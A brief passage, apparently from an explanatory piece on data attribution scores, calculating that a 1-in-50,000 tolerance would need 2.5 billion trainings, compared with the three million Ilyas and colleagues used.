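Ruling out even a doubling of one person's score would require shrinking the tolerance to about 1 in 50,000. At that tolerance, 1/ε² is 2.5 billion trainings, far more than the three million Ilyas and colleagues needed to calculate the scores from scratch.
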